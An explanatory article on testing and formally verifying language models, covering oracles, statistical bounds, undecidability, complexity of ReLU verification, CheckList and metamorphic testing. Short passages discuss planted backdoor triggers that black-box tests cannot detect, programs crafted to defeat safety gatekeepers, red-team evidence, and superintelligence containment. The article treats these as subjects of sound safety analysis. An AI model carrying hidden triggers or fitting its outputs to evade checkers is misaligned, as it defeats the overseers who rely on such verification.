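# Symbolic testing, behavioural testing and formal verification of language models

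## What symbolic testing, behavioural testing and formal verification are

Symbolic testing, behavioural testing and formal verification are three ways to find out what a language model can do and whether it will do it reliably. Behavioural testing means giving the model inputs and judging its outputs, without using its internals. Symbolic testing uses cases that are generated, solved or graded from an explicit formal description of the task or of a program. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set. All three come from software engineering, where people used them on ordinary programs for decades before trying them on language models.

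### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters and often whole words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains how byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts with about a hundred single characters, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds that pair as a new unit. The resulting vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand tokens.

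A language model takes a text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In symbols, it is a function from a text x to a distribution p(y | x), where y is any token or a special end marker. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, gives this as the informal definition that most papers in the field assume.

A response takes many such steps. Software around the model picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the end marker. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product:

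p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The decoding procedure is the rule for picking tokens. A deterministic rule, such as always taking the most probable token, should give the same response to a question every time. A stochastic rule draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so responses to the same question can differ. Suppose a model gives "91" a probability of 0.98 after "34 + 57 =". It is right every time under the deterministic rule and wrong about one time in fifty under the stochastic one. The claim that the model gets this sum right is therefore definite only if the decoding procedure is specified.

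### Specifications and oracles

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes testing as any activity that aims to detect differences between existing and required behaviour. Besides the model, this requires a specification and an oracle. The specification is the exact statement of the property that a test checks or a proof establishes. The oracle is a procedure that decides whether a given output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces this use of the word "oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

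A calculator can check a language model's arithmetic, but most of what people ask of a model has no oracle that convenient. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, examined five open-source testing tools and found oracles ranging from simple string matching to a second language model acting as judge. In their example of a customer-service system, a reply fails if it is polite but wrong, or valid but rude. Testers who lack a correct answer to compare with can sometimes use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way.

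Oracles can be wrong, and Barr and colleagues classify their errors by comparison with an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For the question "What is 34 plus 57?", an oracle that accepts only the exact string "91" is sound but incomplete, because it rejects "The answer is 91". An oracle that accepts any response containing the digits 91 accepts that sentence, but it is unsound because it also accepts "It can't be 91, so it must be 81".

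Random decoding also complicates testing, because a model can respond acceptably to an input on one run and unacceptably on the next. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) separates atomic oracles, which judge a single run, from aggregated oracles, which combine the verdicts from many runs of the same input. How to combine the verdicts depends on the requirement. If responses must follow a strict data format, a single violation should fail the test, but a test for politeness might pass if most responses are polite.

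Soundness and completeness have closely related meanings for verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can raise false alarms. Donaldson (2026) gives an example from his own tool, GPUVerify, which looks for data races. A data race occurs when two threads of a program touch the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. To keep the problem small, GPUVerify analyses two threads and approximates the effects of all the others on shared memory. If a program's safety depends on exactly what the other threads wrote, the tool can report a race that cannot happen. Bound propagation, which verifies neural networks by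 carrying a range of possible values through them layer by layer, is also sound but incomplete.

Even when a verification method is sound, bugs in the software that implements it can produce wrong results. Donaldson and his colleagues built a program that feeds random but provably equivalent hardware designs to commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers trust enough to sign off a design. They found several bugs of both kinds, including cases where a checker claimed to have proved something false.

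### Two-digit addition under each method

The claim that a model adds two-digit numbers correctly covers 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, since there are 90 numbers from 10 to 99.

A behavioural tester might write twenty questions by hand, put them to the model and read the answers. This takes a few minutes, and the tester can phrase the questions as people would. Twenty right answers are decent evidence that the model can add, but weak evidence that it always adds correctly. If the model failed on 81 of the pairs, twenty questions picked at random would include none of them about four times in five.

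A symbolic tester instead writes a template, such as "What is a plus b?", and a rule for the right answer, a + b. A program then fills in the numbers, computes the answers and marks the responses. It can produce any of the 8,100 pairs and select them by type, so the tester can, for example, report accuracy separately on the 3,645 pairs that involve a carry out of the units column. This is also behavioural testing, because the program looks only at the model's outputs. "Symbolic" describes how the questions and answers are generated, so the two categories overlap.

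A formal proof requires a precise set of inputs. One possible specification is that, for every pair of whole numbers a and b from 10 to 99, the model answers the prompt "What is a plus b?" with the decimal numeral for a + b under deterministic decoding. This set is small enough to test completely. As Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, when a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing them all proves it correct. At one second per question, the test takes two and a quarter hours and produces either a counterexample or a proof by exhaustion, without requiring any knowledge of the model's internals.

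This rarely works for anything bigger. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a hardware circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing each one took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

Even the proof for 8,100 pairs covers less than it appears to. Dobslaw and colleagues count the choice of model, its settings and the prompt template as parts of the system under test, so changing any of them produces a new system. On that view, the proof no longer applies after the next model update. They also note that repeated queries can produce inconsistent outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If that happens, the assumption of deterministic decoding is false, and testing each pair once does not prove the result.

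Users can also word the request in many ways. One might type "34+57=", or "add fifty-seven to thirty-four", or ask in Portuguese at the end of a long conversation about something else. A vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows 10⁴⁰ different strings of ten tokens, so testing every prompt is infeasible. Nor does anyone have an exact description of which strings count as a request to add two numbers. The claim "this model adds two-digit numbers correctly, however you ask" remains open partly because nobody has written it as a specification. A prover could try to prove the claim for a larger set of prompts that does have an exact description, such as every prompt that a fixed grammar generates. If that set is too large to enumerate, the proof has to use the structure of the network.

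### The other sense of "symbolic"

The template above is symbolic because its cases come from a formal description of the task. In the older sense, symbolic testing means running a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values instead of actual numbers, as King (1976) proposed in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*. Here the term covers both senses.

King's simplest example is a program that takes three integers A, B and C. It computes X = A + B, then Y = B + C, and returns X + Y − B. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5 it returns 9, which shows only that it adds those three integers correctly. On the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃ it returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃. This single run shows that the program adds any three integers correctly (King assumed integers of unlimited size, so overflow cannot occur).

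Branches make this harder. When the program reaches an IF statement whose outcome depends on the symbols, symbolic execution splits in two and follows both routes. Each route has a path condition, a list of what must be true of the inputs for the program to take it. King's second example raises X to the power Y by repeated multiplication. One route covers Y < 1 and returns 1, the next covers Y = 1 and returns X, the next covers Y = 2, and the splitting never stops because Y has no upper limit. King considered testing and proving "extreme alternatives" and put symbolic execution between them. Each symbolic run can replace a huge number of ordinary tests, but most programs have too many routes to finish, so he still classed it as a testing method.

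### Where the methods come from, and what proof costs

Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Taken literally this is too strong, as the 8,100 additions show, but he was talking about black boxes. If you can only feed in inputs and check outputs, and can try only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, you may miss whole classes of critical cases. His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure. He wanted programmers to write programs whose structure made such reasoning possible, but no one designs the weights of a language model with that in mind.

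De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the best-known attack on program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, rework it and use the result, and that nobody will do this with twenty thousand lines of formal deduction about a billing system. They added that the requirement for a program starts out informal, so the step to a formal specification must also be informal, and no proof can cover it. Real programs also change constantly, and they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. They argued that a programmer whose verifier printed "VERIFIED" would still not know how dependable or safe the program was.

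The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, has said that it made some excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with an unrealistic version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. This disproved the prediction, made thirty years earlier, that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof that this code does only what its abstract specification allows runs to about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. The full development comes to about 200,000 lines. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years,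 including a prototype. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and most of the rest went into reusable tools.

Student projects and a port to other hardware had turned up 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144. The gap is large, but this is not quite a fair comparison of testing and proof, because the 16 came from ordinary use and not from a systematic search. The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Klein and colleagues also concede that it does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

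Of the three complaints from 1979, the unreadability of proofs matters less when a small, independent program can check every step. Maintaining proofs takes a lot of work but is possible. Donaldson reports that re-verifying seL4 after one new feature took around a person-year, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe keeping the proof current through almost a decade of changes. Language models are now good at repairing broken proofs, which Donaldson thinks would greatly weaken the maintenance argument. The remaining problem, the gap between what people want and what the specification requires, is probably the worst of the three for language models, because so few of the things we want from them have been stated formally.

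### Three things that people call verification

When someone reports a "verified" result involving a language model, it helps to ask what the proof is about.

The claim may be about the model, the function that the trained weights compute. The 8,100 runs are a small example of this, although strictly they settle the claim for the model and the software running it together.

A formal proof may be about something the model produced. Suppose the model writes a short program to add integers, along with a formal proof that the program is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm the proof without anyone having to trust the model. Donaldson calls the combination of models and proof assistants "a marriage made in heaven", because a model's mistakes can waste time but cannot get a false proof past a working checker. Someone still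 has to review the specification, because the checker cannot determine whether the theorem was the right one to prove. Verifying the program also doesn't show whether the same model gets 34 + 57 right when asked directly.

Formal verification can also be applied to the software around the model. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL have begun a project, Keystone, to build verified software for serving language models to users. Fast servers rely on tricks such as reusing earlier work when two prompts start with the same text. The aim is to prove that a server using these tricks still computes exactly the function that the model's weights define. If that function wrongly gives 81 for 34 + 57, a verified server will also return 81. Such proofs could instead rule out faults in the serving software, such as failing to keep apart the queries of two customers who share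 a processor.

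## What theory says tests and proofs can establish

How much a test result establishes depends on the logical form of the claim. "The model can write a working sorting program" is existential. It is true if the model does so at least once, so one success is strong evidence for it. "The model never reveals a customer's address" is universal. One failure refutes it, and passing tests prove it only if they cover every case, as the 8,100 additions did. "The model gets at least 99% of these questions right" is statistical. A sample can support it to a stated degree of confidence, but only for the population of inputs it came from.

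"The model can't write malware" is a universal claim about every possible prompt, although it sounds like a finding about capability. A hundred failed attempts to get malware from the model don't establish it, because the next prompt might work.

A single success can also mislead if luck could have produced it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this. If a procedure reports a success with probability ε for a model that lacks the ability, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε. A right answer to a four-option question multiplies the odds by only four, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. A working 200-line program is close to conclusive. A failure barely changes the odds if the behaviour is rare, because a capable model would usually not show it either.

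### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n of them independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

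| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | one in a million |

The top row matters in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a shallow protocol, modelled on standard safety benchmarks, that ran each prompt three times. All three responses were acceptable for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. A model that fails on a given prompt more than half the time could still produce three acceptable responses to it.

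Checking a target failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. At one second each, the tests would take five weeks, and a person or a program would have to judge all three million responses. A service that met the target exactly and answered a hundred million prompts a day would still fail about a hundred times a day.

When some tests fail, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For x failures in n tests, its upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would be just improbable enough to rule out. Its lower end is the rate at which x or more would be. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the two ends, p_U and p_L, as the solutions of

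Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p_Uᵏ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) · p_Lᵏ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. One failure in 300 tests gives an interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 1.2% for 300 tests. That is higher than the 1% in the table because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, rather than 5% at one end.

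The 95% means that if the procedure were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, whatever it is. It does not mean that this particular model's rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, a point that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes for the zero-failure case. The tester also has to fix n in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the results look good needs a sequential method.

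Independence is the assumption that test suites most easily violate, because prompts that share an author or template tend to fail together. Suppose a suite of 300 prompts consists of 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and all ten versions of a question always pass or fail together. The effective sample size is then 30. If every prompt passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, compared with about 1% for 300 independent prompts.

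### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Instead of reporting a clean result as a bound, Kaur asks how well it distinguishes a harmful-response rate of p from a rate half as high. On a benchmark the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate if p is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If p is one in 100,000, a clean result is almost no help in telling the two rates apart.

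Kaur concludes that when harm is common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is slightly odd because a single failure can also favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, for example, the expected number of failures in 520 prompts is about five. With that many prompts, a single failure counts against the model only if p is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only if p is below about 0.13%.

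Evaluators can also get more evidence by using a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign of this kind provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate. These rates are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

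### When the inputs in use differ from the inputs tested

In all these formulas, p is the failure rate on the distribution the tests came from. Suppose a model never fails in English but fails on half of all requests in Portuguese, and the tester uses only English. Three million tests without a failure give a bound of one in a million. If one request in fifty is in Portuguese, the failure rate in use is 1%, ten thousand times the bound. Further tests in English would lower the bound and make it more misleading.

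The bound carries over only if the tester knows something about how the two distributions relate. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. No finite w exists in the Portuguese example, because some inputs in use never occur in the tests. In practice, none exists either when a user is searching for a prompt that breaks the model. Kaur adds the condition that passing must reflect a general property of the model, not merely that it has learned to pass tests like these.

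Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the choice of distribution matters. They generated prompts by drawing random points and mapping each to a string of tokens from another model's vocabulary. They estimated how often twelve language models produced extremely long responses and, for ten of them, extremely repetitive ones. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as reference measurements for comparing models rather than estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

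Their work also shows a partial way around the need for three million tests. The method finds a response length that only a small share of prompts exceed, samples more prompts from that share, and repeats the process with greater lengths. If one in ten prompts passes each step, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 runs of the model. The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as response length, so it does not suit one like leaking a password, where no intermediate results show that a leak is getting closer.

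### What no checker can do for every program

A proof can use a model's mechanism as well as its outputs, so sampling error is no obstacle. The limits on proof come from computability theory. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. If one could, it could also decide whether any given program Q halts. We could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then, if Q finishes, performs the forbidden action. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q halts, so checking its safety would tell us whether Q halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program.

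Rice's theorem treats whether a program is safe or unsafe as one question, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers confirming safety and confirming unsafety separately. In its setup, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which may read the code and run it for as long as it likes. In the paper's terms, a category of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members.

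A gatekeeper can confirm that a program violates a prohibition, such as "never open the safe", by running it and waiting, because an unsafe program will eventually open the safe. Waiting cannot confirm that a program complies, because one that has not opened the safe after a thousand steps might do so on the next. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any feasible test run, and certifying it requires a proof of the conjecture.

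When a program follows the rule "eventually answer every customer", we cannot always confirm that it does, and when a program breaks the rule, we cannot always confirm that either. A program that has answered everyone so far may ignore the next customer, and one that has not answered yet may only be slow. The same limits apply to a secrecy rule that requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have stopped before the other may still catch up.

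Pérez-Acle proves that this pattern is general. Evidence can confirm a category of visible behaviour only if a finite record can settle each case and nothing the program does later can reverse the result. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never deletes a file" does not, because the program could always delete one later. People who write requirements can sometimes choose a version that evidence can confirm.

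A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run any program for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that, because someone could write a program that runs the faster checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. A fast checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. For example, the verifier that screens extensions to the Linux kernel rejects any program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe.

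### One fixed network

Rice's theorem concerns procedures that work on every program, so it does not directly limit what can be decided about a single language model with fixed weights. A network performs a fixed set of operations for each token, and a cap on response length guarantees that it stops. If prompt length is also capped, the number of possible prompts is finite. With deterministic decoding, someone could in principle run them all, so every testable property is decidable.

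Testing every possible prompt is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of ten thousand, the number of ten-token prompts rises from 10⁴⁰ to about 10⁴⁷. Running them all at a billion prompts a second would take more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe, and ten tokens is only a short sentence. Random decoding makes the problem worse. Nazeri and colleagues note that the number of possible responses to even one prompt is multiplied by the vocabulary size with every token, so nobody can compute the exact probability of a harmful response by adding up the probabilities of individual responses.

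Undecidability can return once the number of steps is unbounded. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network four units wide can carry out any computation if its output is fed back as input for as long as necessary. The problem arises more simply when a model writes and runs its own code, because its programs are the kind that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to judge.

For a single pass through the network, a prover may be able to use the network's structure instead of enumerating inputs, but computational complexity limits this approach. The best-studied case is a network of ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given forbidden region, with linear inequalities defining both regions. This problem is NP-complete, which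 means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

The problem is hard because each unit has an on-off switch. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without the switches the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), by Sälzer and Lange, uses the same fact to show that the problem is in NP, because guessing which units are on leaves only a linear program. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

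Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why no fast verification method works for every network. Take a logical formula with m clauses, each of the form "a or not-b or c". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input per variable, whose output is the number of satisfied clauses when each input is 0 or 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the 0s and 1s they round to, so the output can reach m if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve all such formulas quickly.

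Verification is computationally hard even for small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves it for deeper networks that are four units wide.

Pérez-Acle's asymmetry between violations and compliance also holds in this finite case. A single input is enough to demonstrate a violation, but nobody knows whether every safe network has a comparably short proof of compliance, and most complexity theorists doubt it.

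The logical form of a claim also affects how hard it is to check. "No input causes a violation" has one quantifier, while "some trigger phrase causes a violation whatever text surrounds it" has two, "there exists" followed by "for all". Wurm proves that detecting such triggers, when they come from a finite alphabet, is one level harder in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that no efficient test will find, so black-box testing cannot rule one out.

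The theorems about ReLU networks do not apply directly to language models. Attention layers multiply activations together, many models use smoother functions than ReLU, and the inputs are tokens rather than arbitrary real numbers. Still, there is little reason to expect the added complexity to make verification easier. Modelling rounding exactly does not help either. Wurm cites a proof that verification in fixed-width computer arithmetic is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete.

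### The Kolmogorov-complexity argument

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit on what a verifier can prove that would hold even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million random digits have much higher complexity than a million zeros. Hasan encodes an interaction (an input, the system's output and a policy) as a string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy".

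The theorem is that a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. This makes it a short description of x, so the proved statement is false.

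This is correct, but it rules out only the proof that x is complex, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s. It does not rule out a proof of P(x) alone. Hasan's corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity, does not follow, and a 'policy' that the output, written in binary, must start with 0 refutes it. Half of all outputs comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A checker that reads only the first digit can certify every compliant output, however complex, without having to prove that it is complex.

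Complexity is no obstacle to certification if a program can check the policy on each interaction. If no program can, the obstacle is undecidability, which Turing and Rice had already established. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible engineering. But this would also fail if the corollary were true, because a fixed program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

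### How much the worst case matters

The valid theorems concern the worst case. They show that every method fails or becomes slow on some program or network, but not whether those cases arise in practice.

Pérez-Acle measured this for the safety rule by generating 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and running each for sixteen steps missed 2.9%. Runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The test for keeping a secret still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, at every limit of 64 steps or more. These errors occurred because the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds.

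Pérez-Acle also wrote a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, at eight time limits. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time ever judged its own opponent correctly. Random instruction sequences poorly represent the code that people or models write, so the low error rates may not carry over to that code. The results suggest that the danger comes mainly from programs that a person or an optimisation process has fitted to the gatekeeper.

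A similar dispute followed a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting argument to conclude that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would stay contained. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objected that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers need to reason about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and CSER replied that designers could build one that didn't. CSER conceded that such systems might still be unpredictable in practice.

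The objection is right about the theorem. Its practical advice, to write code that is easy to verify, is much the same as Dijkstra's and just as hard to apply to weights produced by training.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether the difficulty of verifying hard networks depends on their exact weights. The analysis adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, in networks with weights between −1 and 1. Even then, no sound and complete verifier can have an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This result assumes that an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that networks from ordinary training are usually hard to verify.

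## Behavioural test suites with stated expectations

Proof and exhaustive testing are usually impractical, so a tester has to pick a limited set of inputs and decide in advance what the model should do with them. For years, the standard practice with language software was to set aside part of a dataset before training and measure accuracy on it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that this score is often too high, because the test examples share the biases of the training examples, and that a single number does not show which kinds of sentence the system gets wrong.

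### CheckList

Their alternative, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is a capability, such as knowing common words, handling negation, recognising names or following the order of events. Each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output one way and checks that it does not go the other way.

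Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial systems that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives one test of each type and the share of cases that each system failed in late 2019.

| Type | Test | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
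| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same sentiment | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | No more positive than before | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Each row stands for hundreds of similar cases. A program generated many of them by filling template slots from word lists, which is a simple form of symbolic testing. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three systems failed at least 90% of the time. BERT, a research model, failed 85% of these, although it was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences containing a negation. These were all classifiers far simpler than today's chat models, so the failure rates are now of historical interest, but the gap between BERT's two scores is still a good reason to test capabilities separately.

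Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find bugs. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the systems thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many new bugs, although they and their customers had already tested the product heavily. In a second study, 18 practitioners each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given the template tools found 6.2. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the extra 0.7 bugs are well within the variation between participants, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of capabilities.

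### Testing without right answers

A minimum functionality test needs a right answer for every case. The other two types need only a relation between two outputs, an idea that Ribeiro and colleagues took from metamorphic testing. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces metamorphic testing to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and mentions its use at Meta, NASA and Google. His simplest example is a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,319 can still check that the program gives the same result for −7,319.

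A metamorphic relation has two parts, one about the inputs and one about the outputs:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system under test, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input, which the tester makes by changing x₁. A violation occurs when the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy the relation Rₒ. The failure rate is the number of violations divided by the number of pairs. One relation works for any number of source inputs, and none of them need labels.

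*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example using the tool of the same name. The relation is that extra spaces in a question should not change the answer. The source input is the passage "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", followed by a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. The tool adds random spaces to make the follow-up input and sends both versions to GPT-4o, which answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.

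To compare free-text answers, the tool uses a small language model to score their similarity in meaning, and by default treats a score above 0.8 as a match. These two answers don't match, so the tool reports a violation. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because the passage says only that glaciers form in cirques. Glaciers do carve cirques, so a geologist might prefer the other answer. The test doesn't depend on which answer is correct, because extra spaces shouldn't change the answer.

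### The 2025 study

Metamorphic testing has become popular for language models, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the broadest set of experiments, in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations. They implemented 36 of these in LLMORPH and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and the open model Hermes 2.

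The tests covered four tasks, with 1,000 source inputs for each. On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation. The rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied more by task than by model. It was 12% for question answering, 17% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 25% for rating sentiment, and 32% for relation extraction, which means naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

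Rates for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. One of the easiest relations was that if a first sentence implies a second, and the second implies a third, the first should not contradict the third. The 80% rate was for the requirement that swapping two entities should reverse an asymmetrical relation between them. For example, a model that calls Charles I the father of Charles II should call Charles II the son of Charles I.

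Some violations are false positives, in which the model did nothing wrong. The researchers checked a sample by hand (the paper gives its size as both 937 and 967) and judged 62% to be real faults. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. If 62% held throughout, the failure rate of 18% would mean real faults in about 11% of tests. This estimate is rough because the sample took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many there were.

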